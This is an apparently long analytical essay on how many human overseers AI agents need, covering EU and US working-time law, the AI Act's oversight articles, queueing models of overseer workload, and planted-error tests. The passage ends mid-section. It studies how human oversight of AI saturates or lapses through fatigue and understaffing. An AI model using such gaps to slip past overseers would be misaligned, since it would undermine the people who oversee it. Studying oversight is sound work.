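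### Does a truck driver rest while the system drives?

Suppose a truck driver in the EU sets off at 06:00 and drives by hand until 10:30. The automated system then drives along a motorway for 45 minutes. He may read or watch a film, but he must stay in his seat and take over within ten seconds if the system signals him to. He takes the wheel again at 11:15 and drives until 15:45.

EU law requires drivers to take a break of at least 45 minutes for every four and a half hours of driving (European Labour Authority, *Vorschriften über Lenk- und Ruhezeiten*, 2023). If the motorway stretch counted as a break, the driver kept to this rule; otherwise, he drove for nine and three-quarter hours without one.

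This driver's time was probably not a break under the EU rules, which define a break as time a driver uses exclusively for recuperation, without driving or doing other work, and rest as time he can use freely. This driver can't sleep, leave his seat or even become absorbed in his film. He is in a similar position to the Prague firefighter who had to be ready to leave within two minutes during his meal breaks, but the driver has only ten seconds.

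He has a better argument that he wasn't driving, since the system steered and he didn't have to watch the road. EU law on drivers' working time also recognises "periods of availability", such as time spent accompanying a truck on a ferry, which count as neither work nor rest. But the driver must generally be free to leave his workstation during such a period, and this one could not leave the wheel. Even if his time had qualified, he would still have needed a break before driving on.

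When two drivers share a truck, the law lets one take his 45-minute break while the other drives, provided that he doesn't help. An employer could argue that a driver should likewise be able to take his break while an automated system drives. The comparison works only if the system needs him as little as a human colleague would. A colleague who gets into difficulty can stop the truck, whereas a system that hands over control after ten seconds needs the resting driver to take over.

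The case would be different if the truck could stop safely without him, as Aurora says its trucks can when no remote assistant responds. If he sat in the cab of such a truck with no duty to take over, there would be little reason to deny that he was on a break. He still couldn't take his 11 hours of daily rest there while the truck was moving, because EU rules allow drivers to take that rest in a vehicle only if it is stationary.

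American rules depend more on where the driver sits. They count all time at the controls of a commercial vehicle in operation as driving. Read literally, this includes the whole motorway stretch, however little the driver has to do. If he moved to the bunk behind the seats, the company might try to record the time as rest, as it can when a second driver is at the wheel. That would be hard to justify if an alarm could still call him back to the driver's seat.

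Britain's Automated Vehicles Act generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised system drives. That person must still remain fit to drive and respond when the system signals them to take over, so they are not free to rest.

A sleeping driver also needs time to recover after waking. Bruck and Pisani's volunteers could still be impaired half an hour after an alarm woke them, so a warning of ten seconds, or even several minutes, is too short. If a company wants a driver to sleep while the truck is moving, the truck has to be able to drive on or stop without him for at least half an hour after it wakes him.

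## What AI law requires of overseers, and how many people it takes

Germany requires companies to have a "sufficient" number of remote drivers but doesn't say how to calculate it. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, describes what the people overseeing AI must be able to do but leaves their number, shifts and breaks to the organisation that uses the system.

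### What the AI Act asks for

The Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already covers. Others serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruiting staff or assessing whether a person can repay a loan. Ana's agents pay her company's suppliers, which is probably not a listed purpose, but ranking job applicants is.

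Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, usually the company that developed the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which contains the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override its decisions and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

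Providers must also help overseers "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. This requirement is modest, since knowing about this risk doesn't give overseers time to check anything.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

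"Support" is the word most relevant to staffing, but neither article defines it. An overseer could argue that it includes a colleague to relieve her and enough time to read each request. Her employer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article expressly requires anyone to be awake while the system runs, whereas the American rule for nuclear reactors requires a licensed operator at the controls of a running reactor.

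The law doesn't limit how many agents one person may oversee, but the developer could. Deployers must follow the system's instructions for use, and Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. If the instructions for high-risk agents limited each overseer to 12, an employer that assigned 20 to Ana would probably breach Article 26. But a developer has little commercial reason to set such a limit, because it would make the agents more expensive to use.

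Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately verify it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The rule adds a second opinion, but both people may still be tired or have too many matches to check.

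### The delay to December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the annex, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The EU delayed the duties partly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready.

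A high-risk system that a company puts into service before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Developers update AI agents often, so how many older agents stay exempt will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organisations used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

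### "Sufficient human resources" on work platforms

A second EU law, the Platform Work Directive, deals more directly with the number of overseers. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software hires and dismisses workers, assigns tasks and sets pay. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

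Article 10 of the European Union's directive requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the decisions that their automated systems take or support, and to evaluate how those decisions affect workers. Platforms must carry out this evaluation with workers' representatives at least every two years. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job, a protection missing from Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

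The directive also affects when overseers have to work. Only a human may decide to suspend a courier's account, so a platform that wants to suspend accounts at two in the morning needs someone available then. When a worker asks for a review of a decision, the platform has two weeks to reply, so its staff can do the review during office hours.

An inspector could use the workload to calculate how many staff would be "sufficient". Suppose a platform suspends 600 accounts a week and a careful decision takes ten minutes. That is 100 hours of work, or two and a half full-time jobs. If the platform employs one person for 40 hours, that person has four minutes for each decision. The directive doesn't prescribe this calculation, but a platform would need some response if an inspector raised it.

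EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Lithuania seems to be the fourth, judging by Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged countries to adopt the rules quickly and in full. Until they do, most platforms have no enforceable duty under the directive to hire more overseers.

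Even then, it will not help Ana, because her employer is not a platform. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl criticises this limit because workers outside platforms face the same harms from software that manages them. He also describes the AI Act as product safety law that gives individuals few meaningful rights. An overseer with too many agents to supervise may therefore have to rely on ordinary labour law.

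### No official figure

Neither the AI Act nor the Platform Work Directive specifies how long an overseer may work, when she must have a break or how many agents she may supervise. Technical standards could fill the gap. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the EU's standards committee had not yet published its standards for the AI Act in July 2026, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to follow a break rule in a standard, even though it would not be compulsory.

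Official guidance is another possibility. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidelines that the Commission planned to develop in 2026, including some on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' obligations. *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, concerns different guidelines that explain which systems count as high-risk.

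An AI agent that drafts emails needs much less attention than one that moves money, so a single limit for all agents would be hard to justify. But an employer can estimate how many people it needs from its own hours and workload.

### Filling one post all year

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee with a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them. If she has 35 days of leave and public holidays and spends another 150 hours on training or off sick, she is available for duty for 1,650 hours. Keeping one person at a screen around the clock all year therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,650, or about 5.3 employees.

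Breaks raise the number of people needed. If each overseer has half an hour off after every two hours at the screen, a pattern similar to the limit for British air traffic controllers, she watches for 80 per cent of her duty time and the post needs 6.6 people. Under the EU rule for X-ray screeners, who normally look at images for 20 minutes out of every 30, the post would need eight.

| Arrangement | Duty hours a year | People needed |
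|---|---|---|
| One person always at the screen | 8,760 | 5.3 |
| The same, with half an hour off after every two hours | 10,950 | 6.6 |
| One person at the screen from 09:00 to 23:00, agents paused at night | 5,110 | 3.1 |
| One person on duty or on standby at home, with standby counted as nothing | 1,650 | 1 |

The figure in the last row depends on how hours are counted. One employee works 1,650 hours a year, and the other 7,110, including her nights, weekends and holidays, are counted as covered in the staffing plan because she can be reached by phone. Even if every overseer worked the EU's maximum average of 48 hours a week for 48 weeks, continuous cover would take 3.8 people, so an employer that provides it with one person relies on standby for most of the year.

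Cost explains why an employer would be tempted. Watching the screen around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours, which at Ana's $40 an hour costs $350,400 before leave, overtime and other costs, compared with $83,200 for one full-time salary. The third row shows a cheaper compromise for work that can wait. Few suppliers need to be paid overnight, so Ana's employer could pause its payment agents then and avoid staffing a night shift.

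The 6.6 figure also holds only if someone can step in for exactly half an hour at a time. This works well with four posts, because a fifth person can relieve the other four in turn and still get her own break. With only one post, the employer needs a second qualified person nearby who can interrupt other work. Handovers with a 15-minute overlap at each of three daily shift changes raise the number of people needed for the post without breaks from 5.3 to 5.5.

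### How many requests one person can answer

These calculations show how many people it takes to keep one overseer on duty, but that overseer may still have too much to do. The simplest way to estimate the overseer's workload is a single-server queue, a mathematical model in which one person answers requests in the order they arrive.

Suppose each of Ana's agents sends two requests an hour at random times, and each takes her two minutes on average. With *n* agents, the share of her time that she spends answering is

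*ρ = n × 2 × 2 ÷ 60 = n ÷ 15*

and the average time a request waits before she starts on it, in minutes, is

*W = 2 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)*

| Agents | Requests an hour | Time busy | Average wait | Average wait if each agent stops until she answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 60% | 3 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

Going from 12 agents to 14 adds only four requests an hour but more than triples the average wait. Requests tend to arrive in clusters, and an overseer of 14 agents, who is busy 93 per cent of the time, has few quiet minutes to catch up. At 15 agents the work fills the whole hour, and the queue grows without limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene"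 among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

The long waits depend partly on the assumption that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are still waiting. The last column assumes instead that an agent stops until its request is answered, as one that needs permission for a payment might. The waits are much shorter because stopped agents can't add to the queue, but with 14 agents, an average of 2.3 are idle at any moment. Overload then reduces the employer's output instead of creating a growing backlog, which is probably safer.

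The 28-minute average wait in the first model is also a long-run figure. With 14 agents and an empty queue at nine in the morning, an eight-hour shift would end before the average wait reached that level. But if the agents run around the clock, the next overseer starts with whatever is still in the queue.

Another assumption in the model is that most requests are quick to answer and a few take much longer. This spread affects the wait as much as the average does. With 12 agents, the wait would be four minutes if every request took two minutes. If nine out of ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would be 13. An employer that measures only Ana's average answering time could miss this difference.

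Requests may not be independent either. If the supplier database fails, all 12 agents may ask for help at once, and the last will wait 22 minutes even if Ana was free when the first request came in.

The model leaves out fatigue. If Ana became ten per cent slower late in her shift, the average wait with 12 agents would double to 16 minutes. If fatigue instead made her stop reading properly and spend one minute on each answer, the wait would fall to 40 seconds, and a manager who judged her by how quickly she answered would think she had improved.

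It also leaves out the requests that an agent should have made but didn't. Ana has to watch the agents to notice those, and handling approvals for 12 agents leaves her only 12 minutes an hour, or one minute for each agent. If she took a half-hour break after every two hours and nobody covered for her, the 60 requests arriving in each two-and-a-half-hour cycle would fill her two hours at the screen, leaving no time to watch the agents.

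Sharing requests shortens waits without adding staff. If two overseers answered a common queue from 24 agents, each would still be busy 80 per cent of the time, but the average wait would fall from eight minutes to about three and a half, because a request would wait only when both were occupied. Waymo's remote assistants already work from a shared queue. With AI agents, the drawback is that each overseer has to understand what 24 of them are doing instead of 12.

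A company has to calculate workload and coverage separately. Ana gets one five-minute request an hour in the evening, which takes up only 8 per cent of her time. That workload doesn't justify hiring anyone else for the evening, but someone still has to be there. During the day, one overseer per 12 agents may be too few. A company that ran 120 agents day and night at that ratio would need about 53 people to fill ten posts, or 66 with the breaks included.

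### Designing the overseer's job

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to protect an overseer's attention and skills. Some reduce the number of decisions. Automatic checks can handle matters that need no judgement, such as whether an invoice matches its purchase order. If such checks removed a quarter of the requests from Ana's 12 agents, her load would fall to that of nine agents, provided that the remaining requests took no longer on average than before. They would probably take longer, because the checks would remove the easy ones.

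Other proposals deliberately slow each decision. An overseer might record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption her approval depends on. This could stop her from approving by habit. But if the extra step added 30 seconds to each request, 24 requests would fill Ana's entire hour. She would need fewer agents, or her employer would have to reserve the step for risky payments. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

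#### Breaks and rotation

Enforced breaks don't depend on the overseer noticing that she is tired, so they still work when her judgement has declined. Mitchell and colleagues count this as a strength. They also suggest training people to recognise when their attention is slipping, but someone with a full queue may be reluctant to act on what she notices. A timer that redirects her requests to a colleague would be more reliable.

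Rotation moves overseers between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. An employer could have three qualified people share two screens, so that each watches for 40 minutes an hour and spends the other 20 processing invoices by hand. Covering the year then takes about eight people per screen, but they spend a third of their time on work that the company may need done anyway and that maintains the skills they need to judge the agents. Each change requires a handover, and very frequent rotation could leave nobody with a clear picture of what an agent has been doing for the past three hours.

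Rotation protects both skills and attention only if the other task is different enough, so moving Ana from one set of agents to another would probably protect neither.

#### Planted errors

Employers can use planted errors to check whether the other measures work. The payment system has to block these faulty requests even if the overseer approves them, or the test could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break or retraining.

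However, one miss is weak evidence. With 12 agents, Ana answers 192 requests in an eight-hour shift. If one in 50 is a test, she sees about 77 tests in a month of 20 shifts. If she catches 80 per cent of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Each hour of the shift would include only about ten tests over the month, and the margin would be 25 points, too wide to show whether she does worse in the eighth hour than in the first. Combining the results of ten overseers over several months would give a much better answer, but would make the data less useful for disciplining any one of them.

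Planted errors test only for mistakes somebody thought of. They can show that Ana misses duplicated invoices late in the day, which is a good reason to change her shift, but they are weak evidence of how she would handle a new kind of fraud.

#### Separate roles

Even an alert overseer may have a reason to approve too much. Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody who benefits from an agent's output should oversee that agent, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. If Ana's bonus depended on how many invoices her team processed, every payment she stopped would cost her money.

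Separation is difficult when people use agents for their own work. A developer who runs a coding agent knows what she asked for and can spot a change that doesn't fit. An independent reviewer has less to gain from approving the code but also knows less about it and needs time to learn it. It seems sensible to let users handle routine approvals and to require a second person for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or paying a new supplier. The second person also needs hours on the rota for this work.

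#### A job worth doing

Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted protection from fatigue, a clear definition of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. They disliked checking every test but were more positive about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or settling borderline cases fairly.

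Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with an established model of good work, under which a job should be stimulating, let people develop mastery, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. From this they derived 12 recommendations for the software that overseers use. The workshops were small and each group checked grades for only 20 minutes, so the results are better evidence of what makes the task bearable than of how to catch more errors.

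Some of these wishes conflict with cheap staffing. An overseer alone on night standby has no colleagues to consult, and one who is busy 93 per cent of the time can't choose which cases deserve a closer look. If Ana's employer wanted her to spend ten minutes investigating one borderline payment an hour, she would go from 80 per cent busy to 97, so it would first have to give her fewer agents to oversee.

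## Arguments for and against counting all supervision time

European and American law give Ana's employer considerable room not to count her standby as working time. The simplest answer to whether it should count is that every hour should. The labour lawyer Deirdre McCann (2024), in *Working Time and ILO Standard-Setting on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, defends a "unitary model", under which all time at an employer's disposal counts in full towards both limits on hours and pay. She wrote about people who find work through apps, but the model could apply to any overseer. If all of Ana's standby were at her employer's disposal, the model would count 120 hours of work in five days, and she would earn her full wage for each hour.

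At least four arguments support counting all supervision time. They all work well for active watching, but standby is a harder case because Ana may be asleep.

### Disposal, effort, blame and benefit

McCann argues that if an employee has to respond whenever a request arrives, her time counts as work even if no request comes, because it is at the employer's disposal. She has sold the use of her time, and the employer decides whether to fill it. Meanwhile, she can't devote that time to her family or to anything else she couldn't drop.

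The weak point in the argument for counting standby time is the claim that Ana can't use it for herself. She can't do much with an evening that requests keep interrupting, but at night she would be in bed anyway. McCann allows for this by distinguishing waiting, which is a routine part of a shift, from being on call, when an employee works only if someone calls her. On-call time counts only if the restrictions amount to being at the employer's disposal. So even under the unitary model, Ana's nights don't automatically count as work. Someone still has to decide how much restriction is enough to count the whole night rather than only the call-outs.

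The ILO's standards also differ on whether on-call time counts as work. According to McCann, its 2011 convention on domestic workers counts on-call hours when workers are at the household's disposal. Its 1979 convention on road transport lets countries exclude standby time even when drivers can't use it as they please.

Another reason to count supervision time is the effort it takes. Limits on hours exist because work uses up energy and attention. Vigilance research has found that waiting for a rare signal uses them up too, so it should also count. This answers the claim that watching a quiet screen is restful, but it doesn't cover standby, when Ana has no screen to watch. Being on call can still disturb her sleep, since the ships' engineers slept worse even before an alarm sounded, but that is lost recovery rather than effort. If effort were all that mattered, an anxious overseer would have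 a better claim to have the time counted than a colleague with the same duty who sleeps soundly.

One argument for counting supervision time as work is based on blame. If an agent pays the wrong supplier at 20:40, Ana's employer will want to know why she didn't stop it. Blaming her for failing to act is fair only if she had a duty to act at the time. So if the blame is fair, she had that duty, and because she owed it to her employer, it was part of her job.

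People can be answerable for their work without being at work. An engineer on holiday is still answerable for the bridge she designed, but only for work she did before she left. Ana's standby is different because her employer would blame her for something she failed to do that evening. Her duty may be narrow, though. If she only has to answer alerts within ten minutes, she isn't at fault for a bad payment that raised no alert. Her employer can't reasonably hold her answerable for the agents all night and also say that she was off duty. It could avoid most of this argument by stating in writing that nobody watches the agents after 17:00.

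The remaining argument is that the employer benefits from Ana's availability even when nothing happens, as the Armour soap company benefited from its fire guards even while they played cards. If she gives up some of her freedom to provide that benefit, she deserves something in return, just as an insurer is owed its premium even in a year without a fire.

This argument is strongest for standby time, but even there it doesn't show that the time should count in full. Fair pay for being available may be well below the wage for active work. The employer's gain also doesn't explain why an hour should count towards a limit meant to protect Ana's health. Her employer might also benefit if she lived near the office, but that wouldn't make her evenings count as work.

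Suppose Ana is on call on Monday and Tuesday nights, supervising the same agents with the same duty to respond. An alarm wakes her at 03:00 on Monday and she works for 15 minutes, but nothing happens on Tuesday. If only activity counts, those 15 minutes are her only work across both nights. But she made the same commitment each night, and neither she nor her employer knew which night would be quiet. It seems fair to pay her the same for being available each night, plus something for the call-out. The nights should be treated differently, however, when deciding how early she can safely start work, because the alarm interrupted her sleep only on Monday.

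### Freedom, fairness and choice

Full counting ignores how much freedom some people have on standby. The Dublin firefighter could drive a taxi while he waited for calls. If all his standby counted in full, an hour in the taxi would count twice. An overseer who took a 14-hour standby for two companies at once would be counted as having worked 28 hours by morning. That total makes no sense, evidently because neither company had all of her time. This matters in practice because the European Commission's *Report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) recommends applying the EU's limits to a worker's jobs taken together, as far as possible.

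This is a good reason not to count all standby as work, but it doesn't apply when the duty is too strict to combine with another job. It also doesn't show that standby doesn't restrict the employee. Someone who can cook dinner but can't go swimming, drink wine or take her children somewhere without a phone signal is only partly free that evening.

An overseer on standby has the most freedom when the agent never calls her. Suppose an agent has run for 1,000 nights without a failure, and its overseer has never had to get up. Her effort is close to zero and she can plan her evenings with some confidence, so her employer wonders why it should count her standby time at all.

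Her availability may still be valuable. If failures are independent and equally likely every night, 1,000 nights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent a night, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a failure would cost $200,000 and she could prevent it, one night of her standby could be worth up to about $600. An employer that thinks the true risk is far lower can tell her to switch off her phone. If it won't, it presumably thinks her availability is worth something. That supports paying her a fee, but it is little evidence that she is overworked.

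Another objection is that counting all supervision time equally is unfair to colleagues who work harder. Suppose Ben watches 12 agents for eight hours while Ana sleeps for eight hours with her phone on. If both earn $40 an hour and every hour counts in full, each gets $320. They also use up the same amount of a weekly limit, although Ben is exhausted and probably needs more time to recover. He could reasonably feel that his employer undervalues his work.

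McCann could reply that an employer pays for time, not exertion. Employees don't normally lose pay on a slow afternoon, and someone who has to sleep at the workplace is as far from her family as someone who works there. This is convincing for a night in the operations room but less so for a night at home. An employer could also count Ana's hours towards the limit but pay her less for them, as EU law allows, which would answer much of Ben's complaint. The unitary model rules this out because it requires full pay as well.

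Some people also check their agents by choice. Suppose Ana has a night off and a colleague is on standby. At midnight she checks the agents for ten minutes, unasked, and goes to bed. She made some effort and her employer may have benefited, but she didn't have to be available, and nobody could have blamed her for not looking. American law may count those ten minutes if her employer knows about them, but it would be odd to count the rest of the night.

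Her reason for looking matters, though. If she was curious, the employer bears little responsibility. But if her manager criticises her every morning for what went wrong overnight, she has hardly chosen freely, and her employer has in effect created a standby duty without putting it on the rota. Employers could prevent both kinds of checking by locking people out of the system when they are off duty. Some developers would resent that, particularly those who enjoy seeing what their agents have done, but Ana might be relieved.

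### The cost, and what happened in hospitals

Counting all supervision time would also make oversight expensive. At American overtime rates, Ana's week costs $2,125 if only her activity counts and $6,400 if every hour does. Her employer could end her standby and let the agents run unsupervised. Ana would have her nights free, but nobody would notice a bad payment at 03:00 until the morning. A sleepy overseer is probably better than none, so a rule meant to protect overseers could leave the public less protected.

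The closest thing to a test of this objection came after the *SIMAP* and *Jaeger* rulings, when all of a doctor's on-call time at the workplace began to count towards the EU's 48-hour limit. BusinessEurope, an employers' confederation, warned in *No Deal on Working Time* (2009) that counting inactive on-call time would be costly for business and public services, "in particular healthcare".

According to the European Commission's *Implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2010), only the United Kingdom used the individual opt-out from that limit in 2000, but 16 countries did by 2010, including one that was still legislating. Eleven of them introduced it in response to the rulings, and eleven restricted it to particular sectors or to jobs with a lot of on-call time.

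The rise from one country to 16 partly reflects the EU's growth from 15 members to 27 in the same period. Ten of the 16 had joined in 2004 or later. Among the older members, the number rose from one to six. That is still a clear increase, and the restriction to on-call jobs makes it hard to explain without the rulings.

Some of the new limits were very loose. Spain let people who had opted out work an average of 51 hours a week and Hungary 72, including on-call time, while seven countries set no explicit limit. Only three countries clearly required employers to record these people's hours. The Commission therefore couldn't tell how long they worked, or how much risk this posed to them, their colleagues or their patients.

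Other countries didn't comply fully. In 2010, Denmark, Greece and Ireland generally did not count all inactive on-call time at the workplace. In 2023, the European Commission found that compliance was improving, but Poland and Slovenia still counted only the active part. In *Commission analyses reveal gaps in working time protection*, EPSU, a federation of public service unions, complains that such gaps remain more than 20 years after the rulings.

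Czechia abolished the opt-out for health services in 2020, and Latvia stopped applying it to doctors in 2022. Austria and Croatia had meanwhile adopted it, so 15 EU countries allowed it in 2023, 11 of them only for jobs with extensive on-call time. By then, countries generally followed the rules on consent and records. The changes in Czechia and Latvia suggest that a health system can do without the opt-out, but they don't prove that doctors now work fewer hours.

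These events support part of the cost objection, because governments looked for a way around the limit when counting became expensive. But the Commission's reports describe longer permitted hours, not wards without doctors. Hospitals have to treat patients at night, whereas a company can let payment agents run without anyone on standby. Employers are therefore more likely to remove the human from AI oversight than the hospital evidence suggests, except where a law requires oversight. They also have better options, such as pausing agents overnight or reducing unnecessary alerts, and higher pay for standby gives them a reason to use those options.

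### Between work and rest

If counting all supervision time and counting only active time both seem wrong, a lawmaker could create a third category, count quiet hours in part, or keep separate counts for different purposes.

The Commission tried to introduce the third category in 2004, when it proposed changing the Directive so that the inactive part of on-call time at the workplace would no longer normally be working time. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that under the version national governments later agreed on, those hours couldn't count as rest either. The European Parliament voted to keep counting the whole on-call period as working time.

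Suppose Ana did only night standby in the operations room, from 23:00 to 08:15, with two 15-minute call-outs each night. Under the Court's rulings, five nights count as 46.25 hours of work, just under the 48-hour weekly limit. Under the governments' version, they would count as 2.5 hours. She would still need 11 hours of daily rest outside the standby, leaving at most 3.75 hours a day for other work. The third category would therefore have protected her daily rest fairly well but made the weekly limit almost irrelevant.

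Negotiations collapsed in April 2009. The European Parliament's *Organisation of working time* (2009) explains that the two sides disagreed about on-call time, the opt-out and people with several contracts. The main obstacle was the opt-out, which Parliament wanted to phase out. Parliament's delegation voted 15 to 0, with five abstentions, that no agreement was possible, and the proposal lapsed. The third category was one of several reasons for the failure, so this is weak evidence that the idea can't work. Limbo time on American railways is more instructive, because it harmed train crews when it had no limit and became less harmful once Congress capped it.

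Partial weighting counts each quiet hour as a fraction of an hour. French collective agreements commonly did this through a system called *équivalence*, the kind the Court rejected in *Dellas*. The table uses a weight of one third for the quiet hours in Ana's week and in the two nights described earlier, each nine and a quarter hours long.

| Method | Hours in Ana's week | Monday night, one alarm | Tuesday night, no alarm |
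|---|---|---|---|
| Only activity counts | 48.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Quiet hours count one third | 72.5 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Everything counts | 120 | 9.25 | 9.25 |

Weighting meets Ben's objection and still gives Ana credit for a quiet night, but the weight is hard to choose. With a weight of one third, someone with a 40-hour job could do 24 hours of standby a week before reaching 48 hours. With a weight of one tenth, they could do 80. If the weight only sets pay, unions and employers can bargain over it like any other price. If it also counts toward a limit on hours, a weight of one third implies that three hours of standby are as tiring as one hour of work, and research on standby provides no such ratio. The table also shows that weighting barely distinguishes a broken night from a quiet one.

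Separate counts for pay and fatigue avoid that problem. Ana would earn her wage for the time she was active and a smaller fee for each hour she had to be reachable. A fee of $5 for each of her 71.25 quiet hours would add about $356 a week. Her employer would also record how long she had been on duty, when calls woke her and how much time she had to sleep. She would get the same fee for the quiet night as for the disturbed one, but would start work later after the disturbed one. The overseer whose agent has never failed would keep her fee but would not be recorded as exhausted.

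The ILO's expert committee takes a partly similar view of pay. McCann notes that the committee thinks employees on standby should get some payment even when the time doesn't count as hours of work. But she opposes dividing working time into categories, because the hours that employers call "availability" often go unprotected. Her worry is realistic, since British law separates the two counts and Claire Tomlinson-Blake got about £29 for a nine-hour night at the house where she worked. Low pay for standby also encourages employers to use more of it. Separate counts would protect Ana only if the fee had a minimum and the fatigue record could stop her from starting work.

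### Waiting time on work platforms

Couriers who work through apps wait for orders, and people who label data online wait for tasks, often without pay. Governments recently had an opportunity to settle whether this waiting counts as work. In 2024, the ILO began preparing an international treaty on platform work and described waiting periods and pay for them as a "normative gap", meaning existing standards didn't cover them.

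McCann disagreed, arguing that the ILO's 1930 convention already covers waiting because it counts time at the employer's disposal. Labour laws seldom mention waiting separately, she argued, because it is an ordinary part of many jobs. She also objected that the ILO had linked waiting between tasks to being on call at home, which could make a courier's shift look like standby. She warned that if governments accepted that there was a gap, they might fill it with weaker rules, which could spread to care, security and delivery jobs outside the platforms. This danger is plausible, but a self-employed courier might still prefer an explicit rule to a definition written for employees.

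Unions and campaigners wanted platform workers to be paid for waiting time. ITUC (2025), the international trade union confederation, asked for pay for "all time worked", including periods at a platform's disposal. Fairwork (2025), which rates working conditions on platforms, said the ILO's vague proposals left loopholes for unpaid waiting. A month before the final negotiations, Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) again asked for adequate pay for waiting and availability.

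The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) has no rule on hours of work, waiting or standby. It defines pay as the amount due under national law, collective agreements or contracts "in exchange for the work performed", but does not specify whether waiting counts as work. Platform workers who are employees must get at least the minimum wage, if their country has one. Governments only have to consider whether to require the same for the self-employed.

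The draft Recommendation, a non-binding text meant to accompany the treaty, did include maximum hours, minimum rest and a right to disconnect without retaliation, according to the ILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that negotiators ran out of time to finish it. The World Employment Confederation, which represents employment agencies, says this happened because the negotiations were sensitive and controversial. Sangam Tripathy, who advises an Indian federation of app-based drivers, writes in Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* that the draft should return for discussion within two to three years.

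The Convention may still help indirectly. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, lists unpaid waiting among the health and safety risks of platform work, and the treaty requires governments to take measures to prevent work-related illness and injury. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may read this requirement more narrowly. He also stresses that the treaty sets a minimum, so countries can give workers more protection. Delegates adopted it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions; the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and binds only those that ratify.

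The Convention could matter to overseers too, since it covers online work. Suppose a platform pays an overseer 50 cents for each agent's request she answers. She answers ten an hour, spending two minutes on each, and has to stay logged in for the other 40 minutes. She earns $15 per hour spent answering requests but $5 per hour logged in. Even if she is an employee, the Convention lets her country's law determine which of these figures has to reach the minimum wage.

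## How miscounted supervision time weakens human control

If a platform pays its overseer per request and records only the time she spends answering, it could record three hours of work on a day when she spends nine at her screen. The low pay mainly harms her, but the incomplete record can also harm the people who rely on her judgement, because nobody can tell from the record how tired she may be.

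### Five kinds of miscounting

The simplest way to miscount supervision time is to leave out standby. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The new agentic O-ring world* (2026) quotes a news story about Sharma, a 27-year-old founder who gave up regular sleep because he thought eight hours was too long to leave his agents blocked. If an employee did the same, their timesheet would probably omit those nights.

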